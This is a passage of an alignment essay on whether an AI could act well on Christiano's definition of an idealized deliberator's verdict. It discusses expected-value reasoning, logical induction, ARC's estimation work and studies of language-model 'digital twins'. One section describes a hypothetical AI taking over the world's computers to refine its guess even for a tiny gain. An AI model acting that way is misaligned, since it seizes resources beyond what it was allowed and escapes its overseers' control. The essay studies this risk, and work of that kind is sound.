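Christiano's defence doesn't require the AI to know the verdict. In a later discussion with Vanessa Kosoy, he assumed that nobody could exactly predict the outcome of very long deliberation. The AI would choose the action with the highest expected value, given its uncertainty about what the deliberator would say.

This can work even when the AI can't predict Ada's verdict. Suppose she is equally likely to say "replace" and "keep", and would give 0.9 to following her verdict and 0.1 to going against it. Replacing and keeping then each have an expected value of 0.5. If she would give 0.7 to a temporary repair whatever her verdict, the AI should make the repair. Many important decisions may be easier still. For example, almost every version of Ada would object to flooding the town.

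The AI could also study the people around it, as a participant in the original LessWrong discussion suggested, though the same participant had doubts about how this would work. The definition refers to a mathematical object, while Ada is a physical person, so the AI has to treat what she does as evidence about the output of a program. To do that, it might have to assume that its surroundings are a sample from the universal prior. It might not make this assumption, and then it would learn nothing about the program from watching Ada. Or it might make the assumption, conclude that it is living in a simulation and draw very different lessons from what it sees.

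Another participant suggested that the AI could ask the deliberator which probability distribution to use. But the AI can't ask her directly, so it would already need a distribution to guess her reply. The answer in the discussion was that the AI must start with working principles good enough to let the deliberator correct them later. That seems reasonable, though it means the designers can't leave every question about probability to her.

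### What the AI would pay for a better guess

In the same discussion, Wei Dai objected that an AI might be able to reason about a program in principle but need to run it in practice, and that it might then consume the universe for computing power.

How much the AI stands to gain depends on how good its cheap guess is. With Ada's scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and no temporary repair available, the figures are:

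| Probability the AI gives to "replace" | Expected score if it acts on the guess | Gain from learning the verdict first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.892 | 0.008 |

A good guess removes most of the AI's incentive to take more computers. But if its goal covers the entire future, even a gain of 0.008 may be worth more to it than all the computers on Earth, unless it expects Ada to punish it for taking them. If her deliberation is too long for any physical computer, more hardware won't give the AI the exact answer. The AI could still want more hardware to improve its estimate from 0.8 to 0.81, so Dai's objection doesn't depend on the AI finishing the calculation.

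Kosoy raised a different problem. If exact prediction is infeasible, someone has to say what counts as a valid approximation, and she thought this was hard to do without specifying the goal in some other way. For example, an estimate of Ada's scoring function might be right for 999,999 actions but give a score of 1 to one action that Ada would score 0. Its average error would be one in a million, but an AI that looks for the highest score would choose that action.

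Errors of ordinary size can do the same harm. Suppose a million actions are each worth 0.5, and the AI's estimates of them have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will be about 0.99, so that action will probably look better than one that is actually worth 0.9. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* makes a related point about the deliberator. It appeals to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it, to argue that pursuing a slightly wrong utility function can have very different results from pursuing the right one. The essay concludes that it is best to avoid mathematical optimization in alignment altogether.

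Christiano replied to Kosoy that maximizing expected value already captures the right notion of approximation. An AI that knows how unreliable its estimates are will discount the extreme ones. If the true values of the million actions typically vary by only 0.05 around 0.5, the AI should lower an estimate of 0.99 to about 0.60. This is a good partial answer, but it requires the AI's probabilities to be right about a calculation that nobody can run, including how wrong the AI's own estimates tend to be.

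Kosoy thought that training such an AI was infeasible for fundamental reasons. She expected it to be possible only for certain kinds of goal, such as those where the trainer can easily produce questions together with their correct answers. In factoring, for example, a trainer who multiplies two large primes already knows the factors of the product, even though finding them from the product alone is very hard. Nobody can produce such pairs for questions about the outcome of centuries of deliberation. Christiano agreed that no known technique could build an AI with such an abstract goal, but he was not convinced that the obstacle was fundamental. He preferred methods with more direct feedback and regarded such a goal as a second choice at best.

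### What logical induction guarantees

Standard probability theory has no rule for how sure to be of the result of an unfinished calculation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, this is a mathematical truth and so follows from 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability then require a perfect reasoner to be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2, but someone who hasn't calculated the digit should give this a probability of about 10%.

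Logical induction treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 60 cents represents a probability of 60%. Each day the reasoner publishes its prices, and a slow process of deduction proves a few more theorems. A trader is any strategy that a program can compute reasonably quickly. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount.

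Suppose the market prices "Ada's program returns replace" at 70 cents and "Ada's program returns keep" at 60. At most one can be true. A trader who sells one share of each receives $1.30 and pays out at most $1, so the profit is at least 30 cents. If the market kept making such mistakes forever, the trader's profit would have no limit. A logical inductor must therefore learn to avoid them, even if nobody yet knows what the program returns.

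A logical inductor also learns patterns in results it hasn't computed. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a program that always returns 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists, and that takes longer and longer to run on larger inputs. Let φₙ be the claim that it returns one of these three values on input n. Deduction can confirm φₙ only by running the program, perhaps not until long after day n. The inductor's probability for φₙ on day n nevertheless approaches 1:

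For every ε > 0 there is a day N such that Pₙ(φₙ) > 1 − ε for all n > N

For Ada, φₙ might be the claim that she still wants to replace the dam after n days of thought. An AI with a model of her could run the first few days, notice that her view doesn't change, and become confident about later days long before it could simulate them. If the pattern continues forever, a logical inductor will eventually expect it to.

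But the guarantee sets no upper bound on N. The inductor can assign any probabilities to claims about Ada for the first billion days and still meet the criterion, because the criterion constrains those probabilities only in the limit. The guarantee therefore gives no assurance to an AI that has to decide about the dam this year.

Part of the reason is that traders collect their profits only when deduction settles a claim. Suppose proving the first claim takes 1 day, the second 10 days, the third 100, and so on. By day 1,000, deduction has settled four claims. The market loses no money on a bad price for the thousandth claim until day 10^999.

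Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is no general formula for the waiting time. Suppose a program could calculate, for any claim and any level of confidence short of certainty, such as 99%, a day by which the inductor would be at least that confident in the claim if it had a proof. You could then test whether a claim had a proof by running the inductor up to each of those days. If its confidence was ever below the required level, the claim would have no proof. A program could use this test to determine which programs eventually stop, which Alan Turing showed to be impossible. Better bounds may exist for particular kinds of claim, but nobody has found one for claims about human deliberation.

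Errors may also come in groups. Garrabrant and colleagues construct a series of claims in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, where a single unpredictable digit of π determines whether all the claims in a block are true or all are false. A good reasoner gives every claim a probability of 50%, yet a billion in a row may turn out true. Ada's verdicts on ten thousand public works could similarly depend on one question, such as how much the interests of future people count. An AI that guessed wrong about that question would be wrong about most of the verdicts, even if its probabilities were sensible.

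Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses resources inefficiently and doesn't select which claims to evaluate, so it might use most of its computation on claims unrelated to dams.

### Estimates without running the program

A more practical line of work comes from ARC, the organization behind Christiano's later proposal. In 2022, Christiano and two co-authors asked whether there is a general method for estimating a mathematical quantity by deduction when a proof is out of reach. The example of the primes shows this kind of reasoning. Treating each number near N as prime with an independent probability of 1/ln N gives the right density, along with a 50% chance that the count of primes is even, which reflects ignorance of the parity.

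*Competing with sampling* describes the narrower aim that the Alignment Research Center had settled on by 2025, which is to estimate a neural network's average behavior more accurately than by running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. For example, suppose a single unit returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. If the input follows a standard normal distribution, the unit's average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. This formula gives the average without running the unit, whereas sampling takes about 21,000 random inputs to get a typical error of 1%.

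A real network has many such units in successive layers, and the inputs to the later layers no longer follow a simple distribution. Christiano and his co-authors introduced one approach in 2022 for simpler circuits. It passes the mean, the variance and more detailed statistics of the same kind from each step of the calculation to the next.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method for estimating the expected output of a multilayer perceptron, a basic type of network, when its layers are wide and its weights are still random. The estimates were more accurate than random sampling, both in theory and in experiments. But a network gets its abilities from training, and these networks are untrained. In its summary, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC compares the result to part of the first step of a proof by induction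 and expects the next step, from random networks to trained ones, to be much harder. ARC has reported some progress on trained networks with only two layers and has opened a public contest to improve the estimates for random ones.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* states the conjecture behind this work, which is that for any network design, some deductive estimate does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that design. Even if this is true, it isn't enough for Ada's case. Sampling her deliberation means running it at least once, so an AI that can't run it even once learns nothing from sampling, and might learn nothing from a method that is only guaranteed to match sampling. The AI would need a method that does much better than sampling on a calculation as intricate as a human mind.

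ARC has more immediate uses in mind, such as estimating how often an AI system would cause a catastrophe and training the system until the estimate is acceptably small. A method that estimates the probability of rare events better than sampling does would already be valuable for this.

### Predicting particular people

An AI could ignore the mathematics and treat Ada as a person whose habits it knows from records. Researchers can test this approach with language models. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues recruited 1,052 Americans and had an AI interview each one for two hours about their life and opinions. They then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer a long social survey as that person would.

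The participants answered the survey twice, two weeks apart. Their second answers matched their first about 81% of the time, while the model's answers matched their first about 69% of the time. Dividing 69 by 81 gives the study's headline result of 85%. Models given only a participant's age, sex, race and political views scored 71% on the same scale, so the interviews improved accuracy substantially. The model was worse at predicting behavior in economic games, where the comparable figure was a correlation of 0.66.

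A model can predict most people's answers correctly with little information about any individual. If 80% of people would keep the dam, a program that always predicts "keep" is right 80% of the time without using any information about Ada. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), by Peng and colleagues, examined individual differences more directly. It tested digital twins, which are language models that imitate particular people, built from each person's earlier answers to hundreds of questions. Across 164 outcomes in 19 new studies, the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's answers averaged only about 0.2. The twins' answers also varied less than people's. Detailed records helped the twins capture how people differ from one another, but did little to improve predictions of a given person's exact answer.

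Newer language models may do better, and a record of Ada from a closed room could contain far more than two hours of conversation. The larger problem is that the tests measure quick answers. Participants answer a survey question in a few seconds, and the retest two weeks later measures whether their answers stay the same when nobody has asked them to think it over, whereas deliberation is supposed to change people's minds. A model that perfectly reproduces Ada's first reaction could still fail to predict that she would read the inspection reports on Wednesday, find an error in them and reverse her view.

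Errors could also accumulate over weeks of thought. If a conclusion depends on ten successive judgements and the AI predicts each one correctly 85% of the time, it gets all ten right only about 20% of the time. These errors matter less if Ada would reach the same conclusion by several lines of reasoning, but surveys can't show whether she would.

Researchers could afford to test this directly. They could interview a few hundred engineers, have a model predict the verdict each would reach on a hard practical question, and then pay the engineers to work on the question for a week. If the model predicted the final verdicts much better than the engineers' own first reactions did, that would be fairly good evidence that an AI can foresee the results of reflection. If it didn't, an AI would be less likely to foresee the results of the longer deliberations, unless people's conclusions become more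 alike as they keep thinking.

### What the mathematics of 2026 adds

When Christiano moved away from his 2012 definition, one of his concerns was that an AI capable of gaining power might be unable to reason about anything so abstract. Recent results in mathematics make that concern less pressing. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, and its hardest level, Tier 4, contains problems that can take specialists weeks. At its launch in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of Tier 4. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems. It then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the level saturated.

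In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by another of its models, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A system that can do this can surely understand a definition a few pages long. It could also prove some general facts about the definition, such as that the output must lie between 0 and 1.

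Predicting the output differs from most mathematical work, because mathematicians usually choose statements they have some reason to think they can prove, and can switch problems if they get stuck. The AI has to predict Ada's verdict, even if no proof of it is much shorter than the deliberation itself. Computer scientists have shown that some families of calculations have no shortcut much faster than doing the work. Nobody knows whether human deliberation is like that, but skill at finding short proofs doesn't help where none exist. Even an excellent mathematician can't tell whether the number of primes below 2^(2^100) is odd.

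People can also find mistakes in mathematics. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, which Epoch AI could correct because people can recheck the solutions. OpenAI warned that its results that lack a formal proof might contain errors, and other mathematicians can now look for them. Nobody could correct a wrong prediction of Ada's verdict this way.

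Christiano's remaining concern is therefore more about predicting people than about understanding abstractions. An AI in 2026 could probably explain his definition to a student but might still have little idea whether Ada would choose to keep the dam after thinking for a hundred years.
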